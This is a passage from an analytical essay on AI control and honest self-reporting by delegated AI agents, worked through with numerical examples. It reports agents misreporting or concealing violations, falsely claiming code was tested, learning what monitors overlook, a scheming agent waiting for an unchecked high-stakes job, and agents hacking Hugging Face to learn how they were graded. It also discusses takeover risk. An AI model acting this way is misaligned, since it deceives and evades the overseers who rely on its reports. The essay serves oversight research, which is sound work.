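| Found only through the report | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Hidden | 0 | 8 | 20 |

In general, for N defects, a monitor's catch rate c and a disclosure rate d, independent misses leave

N(1 − c)(1 − d)

defects hidden. Without independence, the number can be as low as N(1 − c − d), or zero if that is negative, and as high as N times the smaller of 1 − c and 1 − d. The catch rate and the disclosure rate together do not settle how safe the firm is, however carefully it has measured them.

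True disclosures also take little time to follow up. In the independent case, the reports add 12 defects that the monitor missed, which take 6 hours to review at half an hour each. The monitor's flags take 3.6 hours of review per defect caught, because most of them are false. If the agents also reported nonexistent defects in 1 percent of sound jobs, the reports would add about 94 false alarms that the monitor hadn't already raised, and each of the 12 defects would then take about 4.4 hours of review. The near absence of false alarms in Lee, Chen and Korbak's experiment therefore matters almost as much as the rise in detection.

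The firm can't see the bottom row of the table, but it can see the other three and might try to work out the rest. Ecologists do something similar when they estimate a fish population by catching fish twice and counting how many turn up both times. The formula is

estimated total = (found by the monitor × disclosed) / found by both

If the misses are independent, the estimate is 80 × 60 / 48 = 100, which is right. If the misses coincide fully, the estimate is 80 × 60 / 60 = 80. The firm already knows about 80 defects, so it would conclude that none were hidden when 20 were. The monitor would also have flagged every defect that an agent disclosed, and this agreement would look reassuring.

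There are reasons to expect monitoring and self-reports to fail on some of the same jobs. A job that is hard to understand is hard for both the agent and the monitor, particularly if they use the same model. The jobs that most need a good report may also go to the agents least likely to write one. *Unfinished-Bench* found that models with more violations tended to disclose them less often. Testers examined 19 or 20 violations for each of the six models with the most violations, and each of these models disclosed between 1 and 9 of them. The other six models each disclosed most of theirs.

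This pattern makes average disclosure rates misleading. Suppose one agent produces 80 of the firm's defects and discloses 20 percent of them, and another produces 20 and discloses 90 percent. The two rates average 55 percent, but the agents disclose only 34 of the 100 defects. With the same monitor and independent misses for each agent, about 13 defects stay hidden, compared with the 9 the average suggests.

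Lee, Chen and Korbak, however, found that their strong monitor missed a large share of the cases that agents reported, so monitoring and self-reports don't miss all the same cases. Their misses may overlap less for deliberate misconduct, since an agent can know that an action was wrong even when it looks ordinary to the monitor. The overlap is probably greater for honest mistakes, since the agent and the monitor can share a blind spot.

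To measure how often monitoring and self-reports both miss a defect, the firm can plant defects and count how many escape both. If 8 of 100 planted defects escape both, the true rate for similar defects could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 percent.

### What a random audit can show

The firm can also have people read a random sample of the jobs that look clean, meaning the monitor didn't flag them and the agent admitted nothing in its report. In the independent case there are 9,413 such jobs a month, and 8 of them contain a hidden defect.

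Suppose the auditors read 300 clean-looking jobs and find nothing wrong. If a share r of such jobs had hidden defects, the chance of finding none would be (1 − r)^300. This chance falls to 5 percent when r is about 1 percent, so the firm can be 95 percent confident that the share is below about 1 percent. For other sample sizes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of jobs read.

One percent would be 94 defects a month, far more than the 8 to 20 the firm has reason to worry about. To establish a bound of 0.1 percent, or about 9 defects a month, the firm would have to check about 3,000 jobs and find no defects. At half an hour each, that would take 1,500 hours, over five times what the firm spends reviewing the monitor's flags. The firm could spread the work over ten months, but then it would have to assume that neither the agents nor the monitor had changed much in that time.

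Small audits are better at detecting large failures. If the monitor had stopped working on one type of job and 5 percent of those jobs now had hidden defects, reading 60 of them would have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one defective job. The firm could therefore audit each type of job separately and concentrate on the types where its agents disclose least.

All of this assumes that auditors recognise a defect when they read one. If they recognise only a share s, the bound becomes

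3 / (n × s)

where n is the number of jobs they read. With auditors who spot half the defects, 300 clean results show only that the hidden rate is below about 2 percent. With auditors who spot one in ten, the bound is 10 percent. Against a kind of defect that no auditor can see, a clean audit proves nothing, whatever its size. The firm can estimate s by slipping known defects into the auditors' pile, but for hard-to-check work it may not know how to make realistic ones.

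### How each method helps the other

The firm can test whether reports are honest on real jobs by checking whether they mention the defects that the monitor finds. In the independent case, the reports mention 48 of the 80 defects found, which gives the correct disclosure rate of 60 percent. If every defect the monitor misses is also missing from the reports, the same method gives 60 of 80, or 75 percent. This is too high because the count leaves out defects that agents concealed. Planted defects avoid this bias.

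Developers can also use checks on agents' reports to train the agents. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a coding agent's report with the record of the work. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the faithful ones. The same model caught only 60 percent when they just asked it to find unfaithful claims. A developer could reward agents for reports that pass such a check, but would have to penalise omissions separately, because the check covers only what a report asserts and an agent could pass by asserting less.

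The detector works because even a false report gives a checker specific things to verify. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to a code repository and wrote "Done". The repository was the wrong one, so the user's request was still unmet. The tests would not have revealed this, but a checker that took "Done" as a claim about the user's request would have known to check where the agent had sent the work.

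Claims of testing deserve particular attention. *AgentSWE* found six unsupported reports from agents building new agents from scratch. In four of these, the agent claimed that code worked or that it had verified the code, although the final version had never run. A simple program could catch many such claims by comparing the delivered files with the last version the agent tested.

The order of events can also suggest that a report is false. In *The Agent Knew*, 70 percent of reports were false when an agent had asked for permission only after taking an unauthorised action, compared with 8 percent otherwise. Some of that gap reflects differences between models, since one model made many of the late requests and lied at about the same rate without them. Within the same model and type of task, false reports were still 2.8 times as likely after a late request.

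True admissions save more work than false claims. If an agent admits that it misread a date format in one file, the firm can check every other job that used that format, including jobs by agents that didn't notice the problem.

Preventing violations also prevents false reports about them. *The Agent Knew* expresses this as a product:

P(violation and false report) = P(violation) × P(false report, given a violation)

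The second factor ranged from 5 percent for Gemma-4 to 71 percent for Muse Glimmer, and attempts to reduce it after a violation had little effect. The researchers had more success reducing the first factor, by reading the agent's internal activity before each action and intervening when that activity predicted a violation. Across three model families, misreported violations fell from 10 to 1 percent of test cases. If an agent reports badly, restricting what it can do may therefore improve the firm's information more than asking it to be candid.

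### Penalties that teach silence

The two methods can also undermine each other, most easily when the firm uses disclosures against the agents that make them. Suppose two agents each produce 100 serious defects, and one discloses 60 while the other discloses 20. Managers who count reported problems will prefer the second agent. Adding the monitor's findings doesn't correct this. If the monitor catches 80% of defects, whether or not the agent disclosed them, the firm will know of 92 defects in the first agent's work and only 84 in the second's.

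A better measure of honesty is the number of defects that the monitor found but the report left out, which is 32 for the candid agent and 64 for the other.

Developers face the same problem when they set rewards. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for a defect it discloses and x points for a concealed defect that the monitor finds. Concealment costs it cx points on average, where c is the monitor's catch rate, so disclosure is the better choice only if

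x > 1 / c

If the monitor catches 80 percent of concealed defects, the penalty for concealing a defect has to be more than 1.25 times the penalty for disclosing it to make disclosure the better choice for the agent. On hard-to-check work where the monitor catches only one defect in ten, it has to be more than ten times as large, and every false accusation by the monitor would then carry a heavy penalty.

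OpenAI's confessions method avoids the problem by not penalizing the agent for admitting that it cheated. If the developer took back the reward for the cheating, the agent would have a reason to hide the next case. The developer can still use the confession to fix the task or grader that the agent exploited. The agent also gains nothing by cheating just to have something to confess, because an honest account of good work should score just as well.

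Instructions can discourage disclosure too. Ozer and Nti first told their agents that a task would be accepted when all the tests passed, which made an honest report of the conflict look like failure. They later added that the specification took priority over the tests and that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. In 280 further episodes with seven models, no agent cheated. The added text described the exact conflict the agents would meet, and a firm can't foresee every conflict so precisely. But it can tell agents in every job that an incomplete result with a clear explanation is acceptable.

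Training against a monitor carries a different risk, because an agent that is penalized for being flagged may learn what the monitor overlooks instead of learning to behave better. Golchin and Wetter cite experiments in which training pressure, even on outputs alone, made a model's reasoning less revealing. Developers can reduce this risk by using some checks for training and keeping others only for testing, so that they don't treat a drop in flags from the training checks as proof of improvement.

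### Tests that deceive the agent

Planted defects and staged temptations work because the agent doesn't know which jobs are real. Used often enough, they could give a capable agent good reason to doubt whatever people tell it. Some critics extend this worry to all control research, which they think makes models adversarial.

Anthropic researchers paused the record of one incident at various points and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers, and in 27 percent when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. That promise was false, because researchers read the answers. It drew out acknowledgments that the ordinary question missed, but a model that learned about such false promises would have less reason to believe a real one.

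In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden accepts that made-up scenarios are too valuable to give up, and proposes three ways to preserve some trust while still using them. A company could list the situations where honesty matters most, such as offering an AI something in return for revealing its goals, and never stage fake versions of them. It could reserve a particular phrase and always tell the truth where that phrase appears. Or it could promise to compensate AIs for harm they suffer through helping people, especially if someone deceived them.

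Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns these ideas into rules that an AI company could adopt. Only designated staff could mark a statement as honest, and the company would filter the marks out of everyone else's messages. A compliance officer would review every use and publish a report each quarter. Even in unmarked messages, the company would not make deceptive offers of cooperation to models that didn't know about the policy.

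However, a model could mistake the policy itself for part of a test. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests adopting such a policy early so that later models are trained on public discussion of it. It thinks an advanced model might be able to tell a real public record from an invented one. Researchers would also learn less about models if the policy stopped them from staging certain situations.

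These proposals mainly concern bargaining with AIs whose goals may conflict with people's, but the firm has a simpler problem. It can truthfully tell its agents that some jobs contain planted defects, without saying which. Finnveden argues that such general notices keep most of the benefit of testing, because the AI still can't be sure whether any given case is a test. But the notice doesn't make the planted jobs any harder to recognise.

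The firm most needs its agents to believe its promise that admitting a defect won't count against them. It can keep that promise and avoid making it falsely in tests. It is unknown how much deceptive testing has already weakened models' trust in such promises.

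## Deciding when a report can stand without a check

Monitoring and honest reporting both reduce the number of hidden defects, but the firm still has to decide which jobs to check. When it receives a clean report, meaning one that mentions no defect, it can accept the work or pay someone to check it first.

### The rule for a single job

Let q be the chance that a job with a clean report has a serious defect anyway, and L the loss if nobody notices it. A check costs k and finds the defect with probability c. If the firm accepts the work unchecked, its expected loss is qL. If it checks first, it pays k and still suffers the loss whenever the check misses the defect, so its expected cost is k + q(1 − c)L. The check therefore pays if

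qcL > k

The chance q depends on the share p of jobs with a defect and on the disclosure rate d. Substituting the earlier formula, q = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd), gives

L / k > (1 − pd) / (p(1 − d)c)

Suppose 1 percent of jobs have a serious defect, the agents disclose 60 percent of those defects, and a check finds 80 percent of the ones they leave out. Checking a report that discloses no defect is then worthwhile if a missed defect would cause a loss of more than about 310 times the cost of the check. If the agents disclose 95 percent, the loss has to be more than about 2,500 times the cost. With an invented cost of $50 for a half-hour check, the higher disclosure rate raises the threshold from about $15,500 to about $124,000.

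*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a formal model of workers who delegate tasks to AI, adds the cost of redoing the work when a check finds an error. If a repair costs $2,000, each threshold rises by $2,000. The model also lets the worker choose how deeply to check, with each further step finding fewer additional errors and costing more. Suppose the firm also has a $10 check that finds half of the hidden defects. With $20,000 at stake, the $50 check is better than no check, but the $10 check is better still. The $50 check is worth the extra money only if the loss would exceed about $33,000.

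Manufacturers have a similar rule for incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes the all-or-none rule of industrial quality expert W. Edwards Deming: under certain conditions, a company minimises its costs by inspecting either every part or none. The same reasoning applies to jobs with equal stakes and equal chances of a defect, because if one is worth checking, they all are. The firm still needs random audits to estimate p and d, and should judge the cost of those audits by what it learns from them.

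A check is worthless if its result can't change what the firm does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this for an AI agent that can act on stored information, verify it first, or do nothing. Suppose a defect would cost the firm $10 million, and its staff could do the job reliably without the agent for an extra $5,000. Even after a clean report and a passed check, the chance of a defect is about 1 in 1,240, so the expected loss is about $8,000, which is more than the extra cost of using staff. The firm should give the job to its staff whatever the check finds, so it has no reason to spend $50 on the check.

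Reviewers also make this calculation, but they weigh their own time and losses instead of the firm's. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which people engaged more with checking an AI's output when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more obvious. A reviewer who has to spend the half hour but doesn't bear the $15,500 loss will tend to check too little. The firm can partly correct this by making evidence easy to reach, for example by linking each claim in a report to the test that supports it.

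### Where the rule breaks down

Losses average out to their expected value only if the firm survives them. Suppose the firm delegates 1,000 jobs a year, and a defect in any one would bankrupt it. Even if every job has a clean report and passes the check, the firm has about a 55 percent chance of going bankrupt within the year. No dollar value of L represents this risk well, because the firm can go bankrupt only once and can't apply what it learns afterward.

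If the agent has already sent the money or deleted the records, a later check may find the mistake but can't prevent the loss, so c is effectively zero. Changing the job usually makes more sense than refining the calculation. If the agent can prepare a bank transfer but not send it, the firm can still reverse a mistake, and the rule applies again.

The rule also assumes that defects occur at a fixed rate, regardless of which jobs the firm checks. An agent that misbehaves on purpose can wait for a job where the stakes are high and a check is unlikely. If it behaves well on 9,999 jobs so that it can do serious damage on the next one, the firm's estimate of p will be close to zero when that job begins.

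*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies this problem for people who apply for a benefit and may misreport their assets. The auditor can commit in advance to a probability of auditing each type of applicant, and applicants choose what to report with that policy in mind. The all-or-none rule does badly here because applicants can safely lie in any case the auditor never checks.

Suppose an agent would lose nine times as much from being caught as it would gain from hiding a defect. If a check finds 80 percent of hidden defects, the firm has to randomly check more than one in eight clean reports to make hiding a bad bet. If the agent would lose only as much as it would gain, the firm has to check more than five in eight. The paper shows that larger penalties and cheaper audits can only help the auditor. But no later penalty would deter a scheming agent that expects to be out of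 the firm's reach after a single act, so the firm has to rely on containment against that agent.

### Four kinds of job

How much the firm should rely on control versus honesty depends mostly on how hard the work is to check and how much is at stake.

| Job | Example | Main safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check, low stakes | Reformatting internal data | Automatic tests | One small error repeated across many jobs |
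| Easy to check, high stakes | Changing the code that bills customers | Control: containment and a check before release | The check tests the wrong thing |
| Hard to check, low stakes | Summarising a market | Honesty | Errors the agent didn't recognise, and later use in a bigger decision |
| Hard to check, high stakes | Research behind a major investment | Neither is enough | A confident, sincere and wrong conclusion |

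For data reformatting, an automatic test that costs ten cents pays for itself if a defect would cost more than $31. The firm should run the test on every job and let the reports stand. It should occasionally look at many results together, because an error too small to matter in one file may matter across 5,000.

For the billing code, the firm can keep the agent away from the live system and compare the new code's results with past invoices before releasing it. Honest reports help here mainly by showing reviewers where to look. Containment doesn't show that the work is right, though. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a website whose agents can't publish a page or write to the live database. A person sees every proposed change first, but the change can still be wrong.

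Checking a market summary properly might take half a day and cost $400. At a 60 percent disclosure rate, the check is worth paying for only if an error would cost more than about $124,000, so the firm will accept most summaries without checking them. But someone may later use one to justify a large investment, which raises the stakes, without anyone reconsidering the decision not to check. The firm should mark unchecked work as unchecked and apply the rule again when someone wants to use it for something new.

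A check on the research behind the investment can be worth its cost and still leave too much risk for the firm to rely on the result. In the earlier example of an ambitious research project, a clean report left a 29 percent chance of a defect, and the real chance is probably higher, since Greenblatt found that agents tend to oversell such work. Suppose the best available check finds only one hidden defect in five. At 29 percent, the check is worth its cost if the loss from a defect would be more than about 18 times that cost, which it easily would be. But if the work passes, the chance of a defect is still 24 percent.

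It can do better by splitting the project into parts it can check, giving the same question to agents built on different models, or investing a small amount first. If none of these is possible, people should make the decision themselves, treating the agent's work as one source of evidence.

### When agents outgrow their checkers

As agents become more capable than the people and models that check them, c falls. Suppose it drops from 80 to 10 percent while the disclosure rate stays at 60 percent. A check is then worthwhile only if the loss is at least about 2,500 times the cost of the check, the same threshold as when agents disclosed 95 percent of defects and c was 80 percent. In both cases the firm will stop checking many jobs. But across 10,000 jobs, the reports leave out 5 serious defects when agents disclose 95 percent of them and 40 when they disclose 60 percent. A firm that knows only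 that checks are no longer worth their cost can't tell whether its agents are disclosing more defects or its checks are catching fewer.

Greenblatt addresses this problem in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026). He writes about AI developers rather than ordinary firms, and about the largest possible delegation, in which AIs do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, handling outside risks and making strategic decisions. He expects that people who don't defer to AIs will find it increasingly hard to compete, and he thinks control becomes infeasible once AIs are capable enough.

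He describes a spectrum from treating an AI as if it were the worst possible schemer, and applying control to everything it does, to full deference. Under full deference, people trust the AI with everything and would be in serious trouble if it turned out to want power for itself. Between these extremes, a developer might keep weak controls that catch some kinds of misconduct, defer to the AI on some subjects that are hard to check, and leave the rest to people.

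Greenblatt also considers deferring task by task, and expects this to be important well before full deference. People would probably still restrict an AI's actions even on a task where they accept its final output. The delegating firm could likewise accept the agent's conclusions in market summaries while denying it access to customer accounts.

If a developer does plan to defer fully to AIs, Greenblatt recommends choosing ones only slightly more capable than the work requires. Weaker AIs are less likely to be schemers, and people can oversee their training more easily. He thinks they would still be fast enough, since the slow part is establishing whether deference is safe, which takes people months.

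### Two conditions for removing the human checker

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, asked in 2025 when a developer would be safer without human oversight than with it. He imagines a researcher who still presses the button to approve each deployment while agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day. That person can't keep up, and in effect approves the work without checking it. People can also leak secrets, make mistakes or collude with a misaligned agent (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended), so keeping them involved isn't necessarily safer.

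Clymer argues that replacing human overseers with agents improves safety if the agents are more trustworthy than those people and more capable in every respect that matters to the task. By trustworthy he means that the agents are about as safe as they appeared in tests and will stay that way until they finish. He expects capability to be fairly easy to establish. A developer could watch the agents work for several months, or remove a year of AI safety research from their training data and see whether they rediscover it.

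Trustworthiness is harder to show, and Clymer offers several arguments for it that a developer could combine. The most direct is that the agents are well-behaved and will remain so. If they behaved safely on tasks very similar to the real one, and weren't faking, a change when the real task began would be strange. But the real task may amount to years of human work, too much to test in full beforehand. Clymer suggests having the agents extend the tests themselves, moving to slightly harder tasks each time and correcting any problems before the next step. This could work if small errors don't accumulate, but he doesn't know whether they would.

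A developer could also argue that the agents can't misbehave successfully, even if they want to, because they monitor one another. Clymer would arrange the monitoring so that several agents have to defect at almost the same time to avoid setting off an alarm. He compares the agents to the subjects of a hated dictator, who could overthrow the dictator if they all acted together but may fail to coordinate for years. He considers this defence brittle and wants it only as a second layer.

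Another argument relies on research that agents have already done under human control. Agents might have spent the equivalent of several years studying whether their successors deserve trust, and concluded that more human-supervised work would hardly change the answer. People couldn't read all of this research, but they could sample the logs and ask whether the agents had considered particular objections. Lastly, developers could give agents reasons to cooperate, such as a share of future profits or rewards for reporting other agents. Clymer thinks incentives provide less assurance than the other arguments, partly because agents with similar goals would have little reason to report one another.

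One critic doubted that people could train an AI to make good arguments about AI alignment if they can't tell good arguments from bad ones. The AI might instead learn to exploit their mistakes, much as an agent might learn to predict what a judge will believe. Clymer replied that each generation of agents would only have to vet a slightly more capable one. He agreed that this depends on preventing the first generation from faking good behaviour, which he sees as the main problem people must solve.

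### Motives that nobody can safely test

Suppose the firm wants an agent to move client money without approval. The firm can test the agent with small sums or fake accounts, but it needs to know what the agent will do when it really could take the money, and the only direct way to find out is to give it that chance.

If safety depends on an advanced AI turning down a real opportunity to seize power, developers can't test whether it will without risking the catastrophe they want to prevent. They have to train and test the AI in safe situations and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. If it doesn't, they may not get a second attempt. Carlsmith considers this the most fundamental difficulty in relying on an AI's motives.

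Carlsmith also gives some of the best replies. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, even though the friend has never had one. He points out that engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt. An AI has to behave well only in the dangerous situations it meets, and if it does so once, that is evidence for the methods that produced it. Before handing over power, developers can also test an AI far more extensively than anyone tests a person. Carlsmith thinks it may not be very hard to reach a point where people would trust an AI of roughly human ability more than a person to refuse world domination.

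His most developed reply concerns an AI that isn't trying to mislead anyone. He imagines training an AI never to press a button that would give it more computing power, then having it meet Miami Dolphins fans for the first time. Developers could leave fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training, then check that the AI doesn't press the button with any of them. If it passes, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans.

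Situations where an AI has real power may differ from the safe tests in a way that one football team's fans don't differ from another's. New options may tempt the AI in ways that nobody thought to test, especially if its abilities have grown at the same time. The reply also assumes that the AI is honest. A capable schemer would pass the safe tests and might recognise a staged opportunity to seize power. The comparison with people doesn't settle the matter either, because the risk from the AI could be too large even if a person in the same position would pose a larger one.

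Greenblatt describes another obstacle, which would remain even if scheming were not a concern. People might need many months or even years to check some conceptual or philosophical projects that represent years of effort. He suggests testing AIs on research that organisations have completed but never published. Developers could also deliberately weaken the oversight used in training, then use better oversight to measure how much worse the AI behaves. If its behaviour barely changed, they would have some reason to expect similar behaviour on work that nobody can check. He expects such tests to help developers improve their methods but not to provide high assurance.

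Carlsmith's objection is less severe for the firm's smaller decisions. The firm can raise an agent's payment limit in stages, and the worst outcome at each stage is a loss it can survive. The objection applies in full only when no intermediate step is both realistic and survivable.

### Why honesty is not enough

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a March 2026 draft by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when an AI could do them serious harm and they rely on it not to. They hand over decisions when the AI makes the choices in practice, even if a person still formally approves them. Kokotajlo compares the second case to a child king whose word is law but whose vizier runs the kingdom, so anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier.

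An AI can deserve trust without being a good choice to make decisions. In Kokotajlo's example, a nonprofit's board is hiring a chief executive. A candidate may be honest, obey every instruction and step down when asked, but still take risks that the board would never have chosen.

Greenblatt, commenting on the draft, said that handing over all decisions would require AIs to be wise and competent on very hard-to-check questions, to be trying to do what people want on those questions, and not to be seeking power for themselves. He suspects the first two may be the larger obstacles in practice. Reliable honesty would help people find out whether an AI met these conditions, but it wouldn't make the AI meet them.

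An honest agent can be mistaken. Suppose half of its research projects have a serious defect, and it discloses every defect it recognises but recognises only half of them. A third of its clean reports will then be about projects with a serious defect. The agent could also get every fact right and judge badly, for instance by recommending that the firm depend on a single supplier to save 2 percent.

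A firm might ask the wrong question. If it asks which of two suppliers is cheaper, the agent can answer truthfully without anyone asking whether either company will still exist next year. An honest agent would mention that risk if it noticed it, but it may never have looked. Before accepting the report, the firm should at least ask what would change the recommendation and what the agent didn't investigate.

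### The cost of checking too long

Too much checking is also expensive. If the firm's agents disclose 95 percent of serious defects and it still checks every clean report for $50, it spends about $495,000 a month to find four hidden defects. If a typical defect costs $20,000, finding them saves $80,000. Its reviewers could use those hours on hard-to-check work with more at stake.

An AI developer's main reason not to check may be the delay, since a less careful competitor could build a dangerous system in the meantime. Suppose deferring to AIs today has a 30 percent chance of ending in disaster, and three more months of work would reduce this to 20 percent. If a competitor has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster during those months, waiting lowers the total risk to 24 percent. If the competitor's chance is 15 percent, waiting raises the total to 32 percent. These numbers are invented,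 and Greenblatt is very uncertain how anyone would estimate the real ones.

Greenblatt nevertheless favours handing off early if time is short. He worries that companies will put off the decision because it sounds frightening, and meanwhile keep building more capable AIs, which are more likely to scheme. A plan he wrote with Thomas Larsen, summarised in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, recommends that by default a responsible leading company stop increasing general capability once its AIs can take over the work. The company would then use most of its remaining lead to make the handoff safe. Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to build more capable systems too quickly and hand off too late, leaving people nominally in charge of events they can no longer follow.

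Kokotajlo similarly expects AI companies and governments to trust AIs too early and let them make decisions too late. AIs might then be powerful enough to take over while people still slow down the useful work those AIs could do. A firm can make the same mistake on a small scale by giving an agent access to every system but making it wait for a manager to approve each trivial choice.

Forethought gives a different reason for handoff, arguing that AIs might make much better decisions than people on many important subjects, and that keeping today's human moral beliefs indefinitely could be a serious error. In a discussion of *ai 2040 plan a*, one of the scenario's authors also favours mostly handing off once AIs are philosophically competent, but concedes that this may be very hard to achieve and may not happen by default.

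Greenblatt and Kokotajlo disagree about how to talk about the risk. Greenblatt thinks it could plausibly be right to give up control even with a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, if every alternative is worse. Kokotajlo accepts that possibility but objects to treating it as reasonable to trust untrustworthy AIs just because companies probably will. The roadmap supports this caution, since it describes takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome even though it assumes a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. Greenblatt, too, would much prefer to buy more time. The case for early handoff therefore depends heavily on how little time there is, and it is much weaker for a company that could safely wait another month.

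The decision is also less dangerous if people can reverse it. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (August 2026) suggests that AIs might return control, for example because they discover that their own values are wrong and are honest enough to act on it. It considers this likely enough that people shouldn't dismantle human decision-making institutions in the meantime. The firm has a more practical reason to keep staff who can do and judge the work it delegates. If planted defects show that a new version of the agent discloses less, the firm will need those staff to take the jobs back.

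## Dividing research effort between the two

The monitors and agents that a firm can buy in a few years depend partly on what safety researchers work on now. Researchers have publicly debated how to divide their effort between control and alignment, the broader task of getting AIs to do what people want, which includes making them honest. The best-known proposals give no separate figure for honesty, so their numbers apply to it only indirectly.

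### An early case for control

Mark Xu, who spent most of his own time on alignment theory, wrote *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* in 2024, when few people worked on control. He argued that people should move between the two fields until one more researcher would reduce the risk of catastrophe equally in either. He guessed that this would split his readers roughly equally between them. He told those working on alignment that there was about a 45 percent chance they would do more good by switching.

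Xu reasoned that safety depends both on how well aligned AIs are and on how well aligned they must be for people to use them safely. Control lowers that requirement. He also considered control much more tractable, because it can borrow from existing defences against disloyal employees and because its researchers don't have to settle what deception is or how likely it is.

Some readers thought success in control research might backfire. One argued that better control would make misaligned AIs more profitable and so speed up the race to build stronger ones, even though people still couldn't trust misaligned AIs with the parts of alignment that are hard to verify. A defender of control doubted that the research would speed up AI much and said it could give people time to study dangerous models before stronger ones arrive.

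### Sabotage or plausible mistakes

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025), Wentworth bases his objection on a distinction between two stages of AI. Early transformative AI has roughly human ability and can speed up research. Superintelligence comes later, and he expects it to kill or permanently disempower everyone unless someone first solves some hard technical problems. Many people hope that the early AI will solve them. Wentworth worries most that the early AI will give a wrong answer and people will believe it.

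In Wentworth's scenario, a lab asks the AI how to align a superintelligence and gets a proposal that looks fine. The lab can't test the proposal without building the superintelligence, so it goes ahead. Extra precautions may not help. A researcher who asks the AI to criticise its own proposal may get arguments that merely sound good to that researcher, since those are easier to find than a real solution. Even if someone establishes that the AI isn't scheming, the proposal can still be wrong. Wentworth finds estimates of 2 to 20 percent sensible for the chance that early AIs scheme successfully, but he thinks most of the danger lies elsewhere.

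Shlegeris replied that this was a reasonable account of control's limits, but it did not convince him that control should get less than about 20 percent of safety research. He thought stopping an early AI from escaping or massively sabotaging research was good on almost any view of what comes later. He admitted that he had never justified its importance with detailed numbers.

Shlegeris and Wentworth also disagreed about how hard it would be to catch an AI in a lie. Shlegeris imagined asking an AI a question whose numerical answer would take a person eight hours to work out. He thought that if the AI had to answer two differently worded versions and explain its reasoning, it would struggle to justify the same wrong number consistently. Wentworth objected that a lying AI might make the same mistake both times, choosing one that comes naturally to people or that most experts believe, rather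 than picking a number at random. A firm that tests its agents' honesty by asking the same question twice would miss these lies.

About eight months after the post, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their central disagreement but never argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming by early AIs to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Neither had made a full case. Wentworth had sketched some reasons, such as that reading the chain of thought might still work well enough at that stage.

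Honesty would help with some of the bad research that Wentworth fears. One reader thought that an AI as good at alignment research as a person would know when its work was slop, in which case an honest AI could warn its users. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that a model trained to predict text may write what a mediocre researcher would write without ever considering what a better one would say. Even if it were honest, such a model could not warn its users, because it would not know that its work was poor.

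Suppose early AIs deliver 100 pieces of alignment research, and 40 have serious flaws (all these figures are invented). Five of the 40 are sabotage. In 15 others the AI recognises the flaw, and in the remaining 20 it doesn't. Control research is meant to prevent or catch the 5, and honesty research could reveal the 15. Dealing with the other 20 would require AIs that reason better, or people who judge research better. Nobody knows the real proportions. Epoch AI's test, in which both models recognised that their repeated runs would inflate their results, suggests only that some of today's flawed research is like the 15 whose flaws the AI recognises.

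Control researchers have since moved towards Wentworth's problem. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Redwood Research and Anthropic, combines three benchmarks for the kind of argument found in philosophy and in forecasts about AI, where practical feedback is scarce. Redwood's overview of its work, *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, includes a case for speeding up AIs' progress at such reasoning because alignment requires it. Alec Harris, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, reports that this proposal was very controversial, partly because the same skill might speed up AI research in general.

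Other events support Shlegeris. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* concludes that known control methods would have prevented this. The incident was a harmful action rather than bad research, though it isn't evidence of a long-term plan to seize power, because the agents were apparently trying to get a better score.

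### A toy model with two risks

A commenter put invented numbers on Wentworth's two stages. Suppose the first carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and the second 99 percent. Humanity has to get through both, so its chance of survival is

(1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.99) = 0.9 percent

Spending a billion dollars on control cuts the first risk from 10 to 5 percent, which raises the chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.95 percent. Spending it on alignment instead cuts the second risk from 99 to 98 percent, which raises the chance of survival from 0.9 to 1.8 percent, a gain 18 times as large.

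The commenter assumed that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving whichever stage it goes to, from 9:1 to about 18:1 in the first stage and from 1:99 to about 2:98 in the second. If s is the chance of surviving a stage, doubling the odds multiplies that chance by

2 / (1 + s)

That is nearly 2 when survival is very unlikely and only 1.05 when it is 90 percent likely. The money therefore does more good in the riskier stage. The next table keeps the first risk at 10 percent and varies the second.

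| Risk in the second stage | Survival without extra money | With a billion for control | With a billion for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 47% | 60% |
| 10% | 81% | 85% | 85% |
| 6% | 85% | 89% | 87% |

Well-informed people disagree enough to fall in different rows of the table. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent in January 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50 percent if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Both estimates cover more than the second stage, so they don't fit the table exactly.

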